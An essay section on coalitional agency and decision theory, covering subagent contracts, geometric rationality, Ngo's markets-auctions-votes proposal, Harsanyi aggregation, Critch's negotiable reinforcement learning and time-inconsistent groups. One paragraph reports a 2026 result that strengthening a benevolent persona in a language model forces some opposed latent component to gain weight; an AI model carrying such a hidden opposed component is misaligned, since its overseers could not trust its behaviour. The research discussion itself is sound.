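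The deal may need adjusting. Suppose one offer comes each evening. On 20% of evenings they hold mushroom and can have anchovy, and on 60% they hold anchovy and can have pepperoni. If both always give way, David gains 2 whenever mushroom becomes anchovy and loses 1 whenever anchovy becomes pepperoni. He loses 0.2 an evening on average, so he won't sign. *Why Not Subagents?* solves this by randomising. If David gives up his veto on pepperoni with probability 1/3, each swap happens on 20% of evenings. They eat anchovy as often as they would without the deal, and on 20% of evenings they have pepperoni instead of mushroom, which gives each of them an average gain of 0.2 an evening.

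According to *Why Not Subagents?*, such a contract is available whenever an agent prefers B to A and can't rank some third option C against either. If no such trio exists, giving unranked options equal utility contradicts none of the agent's preferences, so the agent already has a utility function. Members who keep signing contracts until no gain is left should therefore end up as a single utility maximiser.

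The two-offer example suggests that this test has to include gambles. The coalition doesn't rank any of the first offer, the second offer and refusal above another. With no trio of the required kind, the coalition already has a utility function by this test, and it assigns all three options the same value. Yet the members are giving up 2 each. The trio appears only once we add the even gamble between the two offers, which both members prefer to refusal but the coalition can't rank against either offer.

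The argument is informal, as *Why Not Subagents?* acknowledges, and it assumes that the members agree about how likely each offer is. If each member of the two-offer coalition thought the offer that hurts her had more than a 5/6 chance of coming, neither would sign. They could still bet with each other, which makes other contracts possible. The members also look ahead when they sign but not when they trade, since each accepts only a pizza she likes better than the current one. That is odd in a person, though it could describe a system that a designer or evolution has shaped in advance.

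There is also a somewhat rhetorical argument in the other direction. If a market has no utility function, its traders are missing possible gains, and somebody could charge a fee for arranging the contracts that would capture them. Wentworth challenges economists on this point by asking why they aren't rich yet.

I don't think a representation theorem can settle whether the gaps in a single person's preferences will close. Someone who can't rank a career in law against one in music may choose just as a two-member committee would, but it doesn't follow that she contains two parties who could make an agreement. The argument in *Why Not Subagents?* applies if the members are real enough to bargain, or if she can adopt the completed ranking herself. In either case, someone has to keep the bargain after the offer arrives.

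### A fair chance for everyone

The other way to break an axiom involves a good that can't be divided. A parent with one treat and two children would rather toss a coin for it than give it to either child outright. *Fairness, risk preferences and independence* traces this example to Peter Diamond in 1967 and Mark Machina in 1989. Diamond used it to challenge Harsanyi's argument for adding up people's utilities.

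Suppose the parent is indifferent between giving the treat to Alice and giving it to Bob. Mixing each option in equal proportions with "Bob gets it" turns the first into a fair toss and leaves the second as Bob getting it for certain. Independence requires her to be indifferent between these two as well, so a parent who strictly prefers the toss violates it. *Fairness, risk preferences and independence* generalises the point by showing that even very weak requirements of a fair chance conflict with the axiom.

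The same thing happens when there is no parent and the two claimants form a coalition. In this example the treat is a cake, worth 1 to the claimant who gets it and 0 to the other. The table compares adding the members' expected utilities with multiplying them.

| Plan | Alice's expected utility | Bob's expected utility | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice gets the cake | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
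| Bob gets the cake | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One fair toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| A toss, and another if Bob loses | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.19 |

A coalition that maximises the product of its members' expected utilities has a reason to toss a coin, while one that maximises their sum does not. This depends on averaging each member's utility over the two outcomes before multiplying. If we multiplied the members' utilities within each outcome first and averaged afterwards, the toss would score 0, because one member gets nothing however the coin lands.

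Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in the foundations of AI, has defended rules of this kind under the name *geometric rationality*. His essays are hard going in places, and *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* (2025) rebuilds the idea in smaller steps. Each member takes an ordinary average over what might happen, and the coalition takes a geometric average over its members:

(EU₁)^w₁ × (EU₂)^w₂ × …

where the weights w₁, w₂ and so on add up to 1. If one member has all the weight, the coalition is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser. With equal weights the rule picks the same option as the Nash bargaining solution, a standard answer to the question of how two parties should divide the gains from an agreement.

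Multiplying utilities removes one of the difficulties with Pettigrew's weighted sum. If we double all of Alice's utilities, every product doubles and the ranking doesn't change, so the members don't need a common scale, though they do need a meaningful zero. Suppose Alice would be at 1 without the cake and 2 with it, while Bob is still at 0 or 1. If Alice gets the cake with probability p, the product is (1 + p)(1 − p) = 1 − p², which is highest when p is 0, so Bob always gets the cake. This gives Alice a reason to hide how well off she is without it.

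### The loser asks for another toss

Suppose the coin lands in Alice's favour. Bob's expected utility has fallen to 0, and another toss would raise it to 0.5. If the coalition applies its rule afresh, it will also prefer another toss, which scores 0.25, to giving Alice the cake, which now scores 0. The same reasoning applies after every toss, so the coalition would never give out the cake.

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, defends the parent by arguing that Bob has had his chance. The toss is over, but the risk Bob ran is still part of what happened to him, and the parent may take it into account. The last row of the table illustrates this point. Judged from the beginning, a plan to toss once more if Bob loses gives him the cake three times out of four and scores lower than a single toss.

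Machina replied similarly to arguments like Raiffa's, which conclude that anyone who violates independence will be inconsistent over time. These arguments assume the separability that McClennen's resolute chooser rejects, and someone who cares about fair chances has already rejected it in the static case. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990) calls Machina's reply "quite compelling".

Machina's answer works better for the parent than for the coalition. The parent wants to be fair, and remembering the first toss is part of being fair. Bob wants cake, so he can accept that the coalition's preference is consistent and still have no reason of his own to go along with it.

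Garrabrant's example has the same structure but higher stakes. Alice and Bob are married and will settle permanently in one city. Alice prefers Atlanta. Bob prefers Boston, and his preference is somewhat stronger. Bob has an 80% chance of getting a job in California. The numbers below are illustrative.

| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Bob | 1 | 4 | 10 |
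| Product | 3 | 4 | 10 |

If the job in California weren't a possibility, they would move to Boston. Since it is, they need a fallback in case it falls through. Falling back on Boston gives Alice 1 and Bob 8.8, for a product of 8.8. Falling back on Atlanta gives Alice 1.4 and Bob 8.2, for a product of about 11.5. So they choose Atlanta as the fallback, which favors Alice because Bob is likely to do very well anyway.

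Then the job falls through. If they started again from the table, they would choose Boston. Garrabrant thinks they should go to Atlanta, as planned. He adds that even if they had never discussed the fallback, they could ask what they would have agreed on and do that. This demands more than keeping a promise, because there is no record to check and Bob can dispute what he would have agreed to.

Someone who prefers a single larger utility function can reply that "Atlanta after a failed application" is a different outcome from "Atlanta", and that scoring it high enough makes the couple expected-utility maximisers again. But the score would have to depend on the odds. With these numbers, the couple should plan on Atlanta if the chance of the job is above 1/18 and on Boston if it is below. The outcome therefore has to include Bob's chance of getting the job as well as the fact that his application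 failed.

Others object that Bob could take Boston and compensate Alice, which might leave both of them better off. Garrabrant accepts this where payments are possible, and he chose a large, permanent decision as his example because it would be hard to compensate someone for it.

### Ngo's coalitional agency

Richard Ngo, an independent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, has tried to build a general theory of agents from these ideas. His example also uses a cake, but one that can be divided. Alice and Bob each value cake in proportion to how much they get. If they hand their decisions to an agent that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, the one with the greater weight gets all the cake. With equal weights, the agent is indifferent to who gets it, so it would take all the cake from one and give it to the other if doing so added even a crumb to the total.

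This isn't quite as bad as it looks. If a second slice is worth less to each of them than the first, maximizing the sum of their utilities will divide the cake. If each extra slice is worth as much as the last, they may be happy to gamble on getting all or nothing. Suppose their kitchen can make 12 cakes for whoever has the easier recipe or 6 for the other, and each is equally likely to have the easier one. Baking only the easier recipe gives each an average of 6 cakes, while dividing the kitchen's time equally gives each 6 or 3, an average of 4.5.

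Ngo conceded the arithmetic but objected that the arrangement fails under slightly less ideal conditions. Alice and Bob each have a reason to misstate how hard their cakes are to make. Whichever of them learns they will get no cake has a reason to leave. A friend of Alice's could also sell the coalition cheap ingredients on condition that Alice eats the cake, which would divert Bob's share to her.

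He therefore wants coalitions to use *incentive-compatible* procedures, in which each member does best by following the rules and reporting truthfully. A weighted sum isn't incentive-compatible, even under Pettigrew's Zero-One Rule. An example is two members choosing a holiday.

| | Beach | Lake | City | Stay at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1 | 0 |

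If both are honest, they go to the lake. If Alice claims the lake is worth only 0.2 to her, its total falls to 0.8 and they go to the beach, which she prefers.

The familiar example of a better procedure is for one person to cut a cake and the other to choose a piece. The cutter can guarantee herself half the cake, by her own standards, by cutting it into pieces she values equally. But she can sometimes do better by cutting dishonestly. If half the cake is chocolate and half vanilla, she likes both, and she knows that Bob eats only chocolate, she can offer him a piece with just over half of the chocolate and keep nearly three-quarters of the cake. The procedure protects both of them, but honesty is the cutter's best policy only if she doesn't know what the chooser likes.

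Ngo proposes that members bargain over procedures and settle particular outcomes later. If they could foresee every situation, they could agree on a Pareto optimal plan that covered them all. They can't, but a procedure such as voting, or giving each member control of one type of decision, still applies in situations that a plan would leave out.

The drawback is that a bare procedure has no beliefs or goals, so it is hard to predict. Ngo's remedy uses a different mechanism for each job:

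- Subagents form the coalition's beliefs on a *prediction market*, where they buy and sell shares that pay out if a claim turns out to be true. A subagent that thinks the price is wrong can profit by correcting it.
- They choose actions by *auction*. A plan usually needs control of many things at once, so subagents bid for the right to carry one out and collect the reward. None of them gains by bidding more than it expects to collect.
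- They settle values by *vote*, since nothing ever happens that would show a value to be true or false. Ngo favours a random ballot, which picks each option with a probability equal to its share of the votes.

We can then call the market's prices the coalition's beliefs and the result of the vote its goals.

The random ballot also encourages compromise. If Alice votes for the beach and Bob for the city, her expected utility is 0.5 and his is 0.55. If they agree to both vote for the lake, she gets 0.8 and he gets 0.6. But once members can make deals, they have a reason to start negotiations with threats. Alice could announce that she will vote to stay at home unless Bob gives her better terms. Ngo acknowledges this weakness.

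He had introduced the idea in *Coalitional agency* to explain how an agent's goals change as it learns. His example is a medieval believer whose main goal is to get his soul into heaven. If the believer stops believing in souls, he can drop the goal, replace it with something close to it, or spend his life acting on increasingly strained hypotheticals. Ngo suggests treating the old goals as subagents that bargain over the change. Because an early goal secures its share first, it can keep some influence over a much cleverer successor.

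Ngo admits that a successor will be under great pressure to break promises made by its ignorant earlier self. He tentatively suggests that a self that breaks them can't expect later selves to keep its own promises, so all the selves gain from a habit of loyalty. He hopes to find out whether such a habit would be stable. He described the approach at that stage as "speculative and vague", and later said much the same about the markets, auctions and votes. He has conjectured that utility maximisers bargaining over procedures would often arrive at something like his combination, and cites work on negotiable reinforcement learning in support, but he hasn't proved it.

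### When pooling helps every member

The most exact results so far concern a simpler model. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) represent each subagent by a probability distribution over outcomes, which describes both what the subagent predicts and what it favours. They take this idea from *active inference*, a neuroscience theory that agents act to make their predictions come true. A subagent's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome.

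The members form a coalition by pooling their distributions. *Linear pooling* takes the ordinary weighted average of their probabilities. *Logarithmic pooling* takes the weighted geometric average and rescales it so the probabilities add to 1. A member benefits if its expected utility is higher under the pool than under its own distribution.

Lee and colleagues prove that linear pooling can never benefit one member without harming another. Logarithmic pooling can't either when there are only two possible outcomes. The pool's probability for each outcome lies between the members' own, so if one member gives outcome A a 90% chance and the other gives it 60%, the member who gave 60% gains and the other loses. If they favour different outcomes, both lose.

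With three or more outcomes, logarithmic pooling can benefit everyone. An example with equal weights shows how.

| | A | B | C | Each member's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member | 36% | 63.99% | 0.01% | −0.65 |
| Second member | 0.01% | 63.99% | 36% | −0.65 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.9% | 98.2% | 0.9% | −0.53 |
| Linear pool | 18% | 64% | 18% | −2.13 |

Each member strongly opposes something that the other merely likes second best. A geometric average is low whenever one of the numbers is close to zero, so the logarithmic pool works like a soft veto. It almost rules out both A and C, which leaves B. The linear pool amounts to letting a randomly chosen member decide, and each member suffers badly when the other is chosen.

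The benefit of joining depends on what a member would do alone. In this model, a lone subagent acts by sampling from its own distribution, so the first member would bring about A 36% of the time even though it prefers B. If it chose B instead, its utility would be about −0.45, which is higher than in the coalition. An expected-utility maximiser with these preferences would therefore gain nothing by joining if it were free to choose the outcome itself.

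Lee and colleagues show that some sets of subagents cannot form a coalition that benefits all its members, whatever weights they use. A coalition can also gain from joining a larger one while one of its own parts loses, which is awkward for a theory in which an agent's parts are themselves made of agents. But when a pool does benefit all its members, every distribution close enough to it also has a decomposition that benefits all the parts.

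They apply the model to language models, whose training rewards them for giving high probability to the text they are shown. They prove that, under certain conditions, if training strengthens a benevolent persona while overall behaviour has to stay nearly the same, some opposed component must also gain weight. They note that the components need not correspond to anything identifiable inside a real network. The model also doesn't address whether a member could do better by misreporting its distribution, which was Ngo's original objection to averaging.

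### Is there really a coalition?

Critics have questioned whether agents in general have subagents. An ordinary chess engine has none, since it just searches through moves and scores positions with a fixed function. Ngo replies that the division into subagents has to stop somewhere, and that it stops at parts whose tasks are so narrow that it hardly matters whether we call them maximisers. He expects coalitions in agents that have to form new concepts. One part of such an agent may have a clever plan that another part can't analyse but still has reason to distrust, and a coalition lets the second part object.

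A coalition may also work so well that one can predict its behaviour without considering its members. The Portuguese man o' war looks like a jellyfish but is a colony of small organisms that have specialised in floating, stinging, digesting or reproducing. One can still predict what it does by treating it as a single animal. Critics expect the subagents of any highly optimised agent to become similarly irrelevant to predicting its behaviour. Ngo agrees that coalitions and expected-utility maximisers would behave alike at the limit of perfect planning, but he thinks that limit lies far beyond even superhuman agents.

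This dispute is about words, but it has some substance. Economists study voting rules, auctions and bargaining solutions, which they call mechanisms. In their terms, Alice and Bob have preferences and a method for choosing a city, but the couple itself has no preferences, so it is unsurprising that the method violates an axiom about preferences. Garrabrant asks in response why the couple should be any less capable of having preferences than Bob, who may himself be a collection of competing interests.

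Instead of sharing power, the members could draw lots for a leader, who would then be an ordinary expected-utility maximiser. Ngo replies that this is usually wasteful. In the holiday example, a random leader gives Alice an expected utility of 0.5 and Bob 0.55, while going to the lake would give them 0.8 and 0.6. With a single cake, though, no compromise is available, and drawing lots for a leader is as fair as tossing a coin for the cake. The loser also has the same reason to ask for another draw as they would have to ask for another toss.

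## Does efficiency turn a coalition into an expected-utility maximiser?

Members who care about results have a reason to insist on a Pareto optimal policy and reject wasteful arrangements, such as drawing lots for a leader when a compromise is available. Critics of Ngo's proposal think expected-utility theory therefore still applies to the coalition, because an expected-utility maximiser could have chosen any Pareto optimal policy that the members agree on.

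### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 John Harsanyi gave conditions under which a group has to add up its members' utilities. Every member satisfies the four axioms, and so does the group. Whenever all the members are indifferent between two options, the group is indifferent too. The group's utility function must then have the form

U = c + w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + …

where c is a constant and the weights are the same for every decision. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, states the theorem in this form, with the caveat that the members and the group must all use the same probabilities.

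The sum follows from the independence axiom. Since the group is indifferent whenever its members are, its utility depends only on theirs. Suppose one option gives two members utilities of 30 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 30. A fair toss between the options gives each member an expected utility of 15, and an expected-utility maximiser must value the toss at the average of its utilities for the two options. The same is true of every other mixture, so the group's utility must be linear in its members' utilities. Garrabrant's product rule violates this requirement because it prefers the toss to both options.

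The conditions allow negative weights, which Pitis accepts so that a group can oppose the wishes of a sociopath. All the weights are positive if the group must also prefer any option that is better for some members and worse for none.

Garrabrant can reject this argument at the start, since he denies that a coalition has to satisfy independence. The argument from efficiency is harder for him to avoid because it assumes nothing about the coalition's own preferences.

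### The Pareto frontier

Suppose Alice and Bob own a robot that will hand out a cake. Each values no cake at 0, half at 20 and all of it at 30. The numbers come from *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017). We can plot each policy as a point, with Alice's expected utility on the horizontal axis and Bob's on the vertical. Giving Alice everything is (30, 0), splitting the cake is (20, 20), and giving Bob everything is (0, 30).

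If the robot can randomise, it can also reach every point on a straight line between two of these points. For example, tossing a fair coin between splitting the cake and giving it all to Alice results in (25, 10). The available points therefore fill a shape with no dents. Its outer edge, running from (0, 30) through (20, 20) to (30, 0), is the Pareto frontier.

If Alice's utility has weight w and Bob's has weight 1 − w, policies with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and raising the sum moves the line outwards. The last points the line touches before leaving the shape are the policies with the highest sum. Since the shape has no dents, every point on the frontier is among the last points touched for some choice of weights, so every Pareto optimal policy maximises some fixed weighted sum of the members' utilities. Conversely, any policy that maximises a sum with positive weights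 is Pareto optimal, because a gain for one member without a loss for the other would have raised the sum. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, call a version of this result the Polytope Lemma.

In the cake example, the robot splits the cake if Alice's weight w is between 1/3 and 2/3, and gives her all of it if w is higher. At exactly 2/3, both options have a weighted sum of 20, and so does every lottery between them. If Alice and Bob have agreed on expected utilities of (25, 10), the robot can achieve them only by tossing a coin to choose between the two options. But giving Alice the whole cake would maximise the weighted sum equally well, so the weights don't fully specify what they agreed. Critch suggests altering their utility functions very slightly to make the frontier curved.

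When the frontier is curved, the robot doesn't need to toss a coin. Suppose it can cut the cake anywhere and each member values a share s at √s. A coin toss for the whole cake is worth 0.5 to each member, while half the cake is worth about 0.71. Each division of the cake uniquely maximises the weighted sum of their utilities for one pair of weights. With weights of 0.6 for Alice and 0.4 for Bob, Alice gets 69% of the cake.

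Ngo's critics expect most real frontiers to be curved, because agents want more complicated things than one cake. Two agents who merge would then usually become a single expected-utility maximiser straight away. If their bargain fell on a flat stretch, they would toss a coin once and become whichever maximiser it picked. Ngo points out that Harsanyi's theorem requires one weighted sum, not a lottery over several. He is right about the coalition before the toss, if it strictly prefers tossing, but after the toss the merged agent is an ordinary maximiser.

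### What the weights leave out

Merging would also solve part of the problem in Garrabrant's example of the married couple. They want to fall back on Atlanta if Bob doesn't get the job in California, although they would choose Boston if they started afresh. Suppose they hand the decision to an agent that gives Alice's utilities a weight of 0.7 and Bob's 0.3. With the illustrative numbers used earlier, California scores 3.7, Atlanta 2.4 and Boston 1.9. The agent picks California if Bob gets the job and Atlanta if he doesn't, and it doesn't want to reconsider once he is turned down.

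But these weights work only for this bargain. The agent prefers Atlanta to Boston only if Alice's weight is above 0.6. If there had never been a job in California, the couple would have chosen Boston, which requires a weight below 0.6. Each choice is efficient, but no single pair of weights strictly favours both. So a coalition that bargains separately over each problem can be efficient every time without one utility function that covers all its choices. To get such a function, the members would have to bargain once over one policy covering every situation they might face, which Ngo thinks they can't do.

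His worries about lying and leaving limit what we can conclude from the theorem about real coalitions, but they don't refute it, because it assumes that the utilities are known and the agreement is binding. Critch also lists honesty as an unsolved problem. Alice might exaggerate how well she would do without Bob to get a larger weight. Efficiency also doesn't determine what the weights should be. Even ignoring Bob completely is efficient, though he would never agree to it.

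### Betting with influence

The argument so far assumes that Alice and Bob agree about the facts. Now suppose that the cake may turn out to be red or green. Neither of them cares about the colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. They could tell the robot to give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this, based on their own beliefs, so they both prefer it to splitting the cake, which would give them 20 each.

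A robot with fixed weights can't carry out this bet. Once it has seen the cake, the colour doesn't affect any of the scores. Depending on the weights, it will give everything to Bob, split the cake or give everything to Alice, whatever the colour. Critch notes that the robot can't use the colour to break a tie either, because giving everything to Alice and giving everything to Bob are never tied for best.

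He then proves what an efficient policy requires. The robot must judge each member's prospects by that member's own beliefs. It must also multiply each member's weight by the probability that the member gave to what the robot has observed, given what it has done:

new weight of member j ∝ old weight × P_j(observations)

Suppose two members start with equal weights, and an event occurs that the first thought 80% likely and the second 20% likely. Multiplying each member's weight by their probability gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Rescaling these to add up to 1 gives new weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Another event like this would change the weights to about 0.94 and 0.06. If the next event were instead one that the second member had thought four times as likely as the first member did, the weights would become equal again.

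With equal starting weights, a red cake raises Alice's weight to 0.9. Giving her the whole cake then scores 27, against 20 for splitting it, so the robot gives it all to her, as the bet requires. If each member had been only 60% sure of the colour, the winner's weight would have risen to 0.6 and the robot would have split the cake. Both members would have wanted that too, because the bet would have been worth only 18 to each of them.

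Both members have a reason to accept the shifting weights in advance, because fixed weights could leave a bet that both would like to make. If they have the same beliefs, they give every observation the same probability, so the weights never change and the coalition maximises Harsanyi's weighted sum of their utilities.

It is less clear that the bet is good for them. If the true chance of red is p, the bet is really worth 30p to Alice and 30(1 − p) to Bob, a total of 30, whereas splitting the cake gives them a total of 40. The bet lowers the total whatever probability they might agree on, and it looks attractive only because they disagree. Pitis similarly objects that bargaining like this gives a poor result when the agent is better informed than the people it serves. He would prefer to bring their probabilities together first.

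Critch partly anticipates this by assuming that the members know each other's beliefs and still disagree. This assumption would be unrealistic if Alice knew Bob had seen something she hadn't, because his opinion would then be evidence for her. Critch suggests that she might give up some of her weight in return for Bob's information.

### Whose model is true?

Shifting weights look like a departure from expected-utility theory, but Critch's proof rests on an ordinary expected-utility maximiser. He builds one larger decision problem out of the two members' views. At the start, a hidden coin lands on "Alice" with probability w₁ or on "Bob" with probability w₂. If it lands on "Alice", the world works as she believes and her utility function is the correct one. If it lands on "Bob", the same goes for his beliefs and utilities. The robot never sees the coin. The expected utility of a policy in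 this problem is

w₁ × (its value to Alice by her beliefs) + w₂ × (its value to Bob by his beliefs).

This is the sum that a Pareto optimal policy maximises, so the efficient policies are those that solve the larger problem for some choice of weights. As the robot makes observations, it uses Bayes's rule to update the probability of each side of the coin, and these probabilities are the members' shifting weights. The utility function stays fixed, but its outcomes now include whose model is true.

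This supports the view that one larger utility function is enough. If we know the members' beliefs, utilities and starting weights, we can use that function to predict how influence will shift between them after every possible observation. We couldn't do this with a function that assigns 1 to whatever the agent does.

Describing the robot as an expected-utility maximiser requires a hidden variable that nobody believes in. Alice doesn't think that a red cake makes her wishes more important than Bob's, and Critch calls the variable a fiction. The robot's beliefs and values are also hard to separate. We could double all of Alice's utilities and halve her starting weight relative to Bob's without changing anything the robot does, much as only the product of weight and utility mattered in Kreps's formula. A weight of 0.8 therefore can't measure the robot's confidence in Alice's model until we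 fix a scale for her utilities. In the example above, however, her weight relative to Bob's rises by a factor of four whatever scale we choose.

Critch speculates that people may sometimes do something similar. Someone who weighs several outlooks, each with its own factual beliefs and values, might feel that observing the world answers a moral question.

### A test on a frozen lake

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a small agent of this kind that moves around a grid on behalf of two simulated principals. The first principal wants it to reach goal 1 and believes that its moves always succeed. The second wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that the ground is slippery, so that each move has a 20% chance of sending it to the wrong square.

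In one run, moves always succeeded. The agent first headed for goal 2, but after eight successful moves it turned towards goal 1. The first principal considered each success certain and the second considered it 80% likely, so each success multiplied the first principal's relative weight by 1/0.8 = 1.25, and eight multiplied it by about six.

The same agent was then put on slippery ground, and its first move went wrong. The first principal had given that event a probability of zero, so the principal's weight fell to zero at once and for good. Claiming certainty is dangerous under this rule, because a member loses all its influence if something it had ruled out happens even once.

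Desai and colleagues also estimated how the losing principal would see its prospects. From each position the agent reached, they ran 100 simulations in the kind of world that principal believed in. The second principal's expected reward stayed high until the agent turned towards goal 1, then dropped sharply. The first principal's expected reward collapsed after the slip. They note that a party whose prospects fall like this may be tempted to stop cooperating.

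The experiment confirms that, in a simple setting, the method behaves as the theorem implies. It provides no evidence about whether real parties would honour the arrangement, because the principals were only sets of assumptions in the program and could not leave.

### Work and play

Fixed weights can fail even when everyone agrees about the facts. In an example by Pitis, an agent chooses each day between play and work, and has one interest that values play and another that values work. A day of play is worth 0.5 to the first, which discounts by a factor of 0.5 per day. A day of work is worth 0.3 to the second, which discounts by a factor of 0.9 per day. Both discount exponentially, so an agent with only one of these interests would carry out its plans. The coalition adds the two interests' values with equal weights.

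| Plan | Value of play | Value of work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play today and tomorrow, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play for one day and then work. Playing today gains 0.5 and loses 0.3. Seen from today, playing tomorrow would gain only 0.25 and lose 0.27, so the agent intends to work tomorrow. But the next day it recalculates, finds that playing that day gains 0.5 and loses 0.3, and puts off work again. It does this every day and ends up following the worst plan in the table.

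Pitis proves that no choice of weights can solve this problem in general. He asks for a rule that turns the members' preferences into a coalition's preferences and meets these conditions:

- *Expected utility*: the coalition's preferences satisfy the standard axioms, as each member's do.
- *Dynamic consistency*: the coalition ranks tomorrow's plans today as it will rank them tomorrow. Each member does this too.
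- *Pareto indifference*: if every member is indifferent between two options, so is the coalition.
- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule works for any preferences the members may have, including different discount factors.
- *Sensitivity*: every member's preferences can make a difference to the coalition's.

As long as there are at least three policies and none is a mixture of the other two, no rule satisfies all of these.

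The reason is fairly simple when the discount factors are constant. Harsanyi's theorem gives the coalition fixed weights w₁ and w₂. Let V₁ and V₂ be the values to the members of everything from tomorrow on, and γ₁ and γ₂ their discount factors. Today the coalition ranks tomorrow's plans by

w₁γ₁V₁ + w₂γ₂V₂,

and tomorrow it will rank them by w₁V₁ + w₂V₂. If the members' interests can vary separately, the two rankings always agree only if γ₁ = γ₂. But unrestricted domain allows the members to have different discount factors.

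### Remembering the past

One could avoid this result by dropping a condition on the list, for instance by admitting only equally patient members or ignoring all but one member. Pitis instead drops the unstated assumption that the coalition's preferences depend only on its present situation. He lets each member's weight depend on the past, multiplying it at every step by that member's discount factor.

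In the example, the weights of play and work are 1 and 1 on the first day, 0.5 and 0.9 on the second, and 0.25 and 0.81 on the third. On the second day, playing gains 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and loses 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, as the agent calculated the day before, so it goes to work. The agent only needs to count the days to work out these weights. In Pitis's general model, a member's discount factor can depend on the situation and on what the agent does, so the agent has to keep a record of its past, for which one extra number per member is enough.

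Pitis's rule multiplies a member's weight by a discount factor, and Critch's multiplies it by a probability, so the two rules have the same form. We can read a discount factor as the probability that the world will last until the next day. The play interest then behaves as if that probability were one half, and it loses influence each day that the world survives.

With this larger memory, the coalition again satisfies the standard axioms and keeps its plans. But the most patient member gradually takes over. After ten days, the play interest has about 0.3% of the total weight. It would still enjoy a day of play as much as it did at the start, and it would gain if the members cancelled the agreement and started again with equal weights.

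Pitis has doubts about perfect consistency because it lets the preferences held on the first day decide everything that follows, and he doesn't think a generation should be stuck with its ancestors' preferences. Treating all days alike is no better. The best unchanging policy is to work every day, but playing on the first day and working on every later one is better for the first day and no worse for the others.

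His compromise, *historical discounting*, lets old preferences fade. At each step the agent averages the weights inherited from the past with fresh ones, and a number η between 0 and 1 sets how much the past counts. He tries this on an agent that, over its first ten days, comes to value play only as an occasional treat. If η = 1, it plays once and then works forever, which is worth 3.200 by its first day's preferences. If η = 0.9, it plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day, which is worth 3.105. If it ignores the past completely, it plays for the first five days before settling into the same routine, which is worth 2.635.

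The middle setting gives up only about 3% as measured by the first day's preferences, and the later preferences still prevail eventually. But it is no longer strictly consistent, so an agent using it will sometimes depart from its original plan.

### Patient and impatient households

A similar problem arises for groups. *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) describes a household in which Constantine discounts each day by a factor of 0.5 and Patience by 0.8. They choose together by adding up their utilities. An immediate benefit of 10 each scores 20, while 15 each tomorrow scores 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5, so they take the 10. If both benefits come a day later, the scores are 13 and 13.35, so they prefer to wait for the 15. The household has a present bias, although neither member does.

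As in Pitis's example, this happens because the impatient member cares very little about distant dates, which leaves the patient one to dominate decisions about them. If a large population has discount factors spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight on a benefit t days away is exactly 1/(1 + t), which is the rule Miller and Yampolskiy's impatient agent follows. An economist who fitted a single discount function to this population would find hyperbolic discounting, even if everyone in it was consistent over time.

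Other ways of combining utilities don't help. Jackson and Yariv consider rules that give a group a utility function over streams of shared consumption and always follow a unanimous preference. They prove that if the members discount differently, any such rule is either time-inconsistent or a dictatorship of one member's preferences. This includes rules such as maximising the utility of the worst-off member. Under majority voting, the group is liable to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so the member with middling patience doesn't always settle the question.

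The theorem is easy to over-interpret because "time-consistent" has a strong meaning here. The group must rank two streams the same way when both are delayed by the same amount. A household can violate this condition and still carry out every plan it makes if it ties its weights to calendar dates, as Pitis's coalition does. But an efficient household with unequally patient members will reverse some of its choices if it applies the same rule afresh each day. To avoid this, it must remember when it made its agreement and have a reason to respect that agreement.

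Jackson and Yariv (2014), in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, tested how people make such decisions for others. Each participant chose for a group whose members had different discount factors. Three quarters of the participants showed a present bias, and fewer than 2% were time-consistent. About a third chose as if they were maximising the group's total utility, while the rest also gave some weight to equality. Most of those who weighed equality accepted a lower total only when the gain in equality was large compared with the loss.

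Jackson and Yariv suggest that an individual's present bias might also come from combining several motives with different degrees of patience. The planners in the experiment allocated consumption only to other people, so their choices don't test this suggestion. They do show that present bias can appear in someone's choices when temptation can't explain it.

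## Are agents outside the standard theory bound to lose?

Defenders of expected-utility theory often use a money pump to argue that an agent that reverses its choices from one day to the next is worse off. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) begins with one set in 1955. A professor has a contract for a full professorship at $5,000. He would rather have an assistant professorship at $6,000, because it pays a lot more. He prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant one, because it is more prestigious for slightly less money, and he prefers the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. The dean charges $20 for each swap. After three swaps, the professor has his original contract back and has lost $60.

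Gustafsson doesn't find this version convincing. Losing to someone who knows more than you isn't a sign of irrationality, so the professor should know all the offers in advance. If he does, he will make the first swap and refuse the second. Gustafsson therefore has the dean begin by asking for $20 to go away. If the professor refuses, the dean will offer him the associate post for nothing, and if he refuses that, the assistant post. The professor knows he would accept the assistant post if he got that far. He prefers the associate post to that, so he would accept it when offered. But he would rather pay $20 and stay a full professor than become an associate, so he pays, though he could have kept his post for free by refusing every offer.

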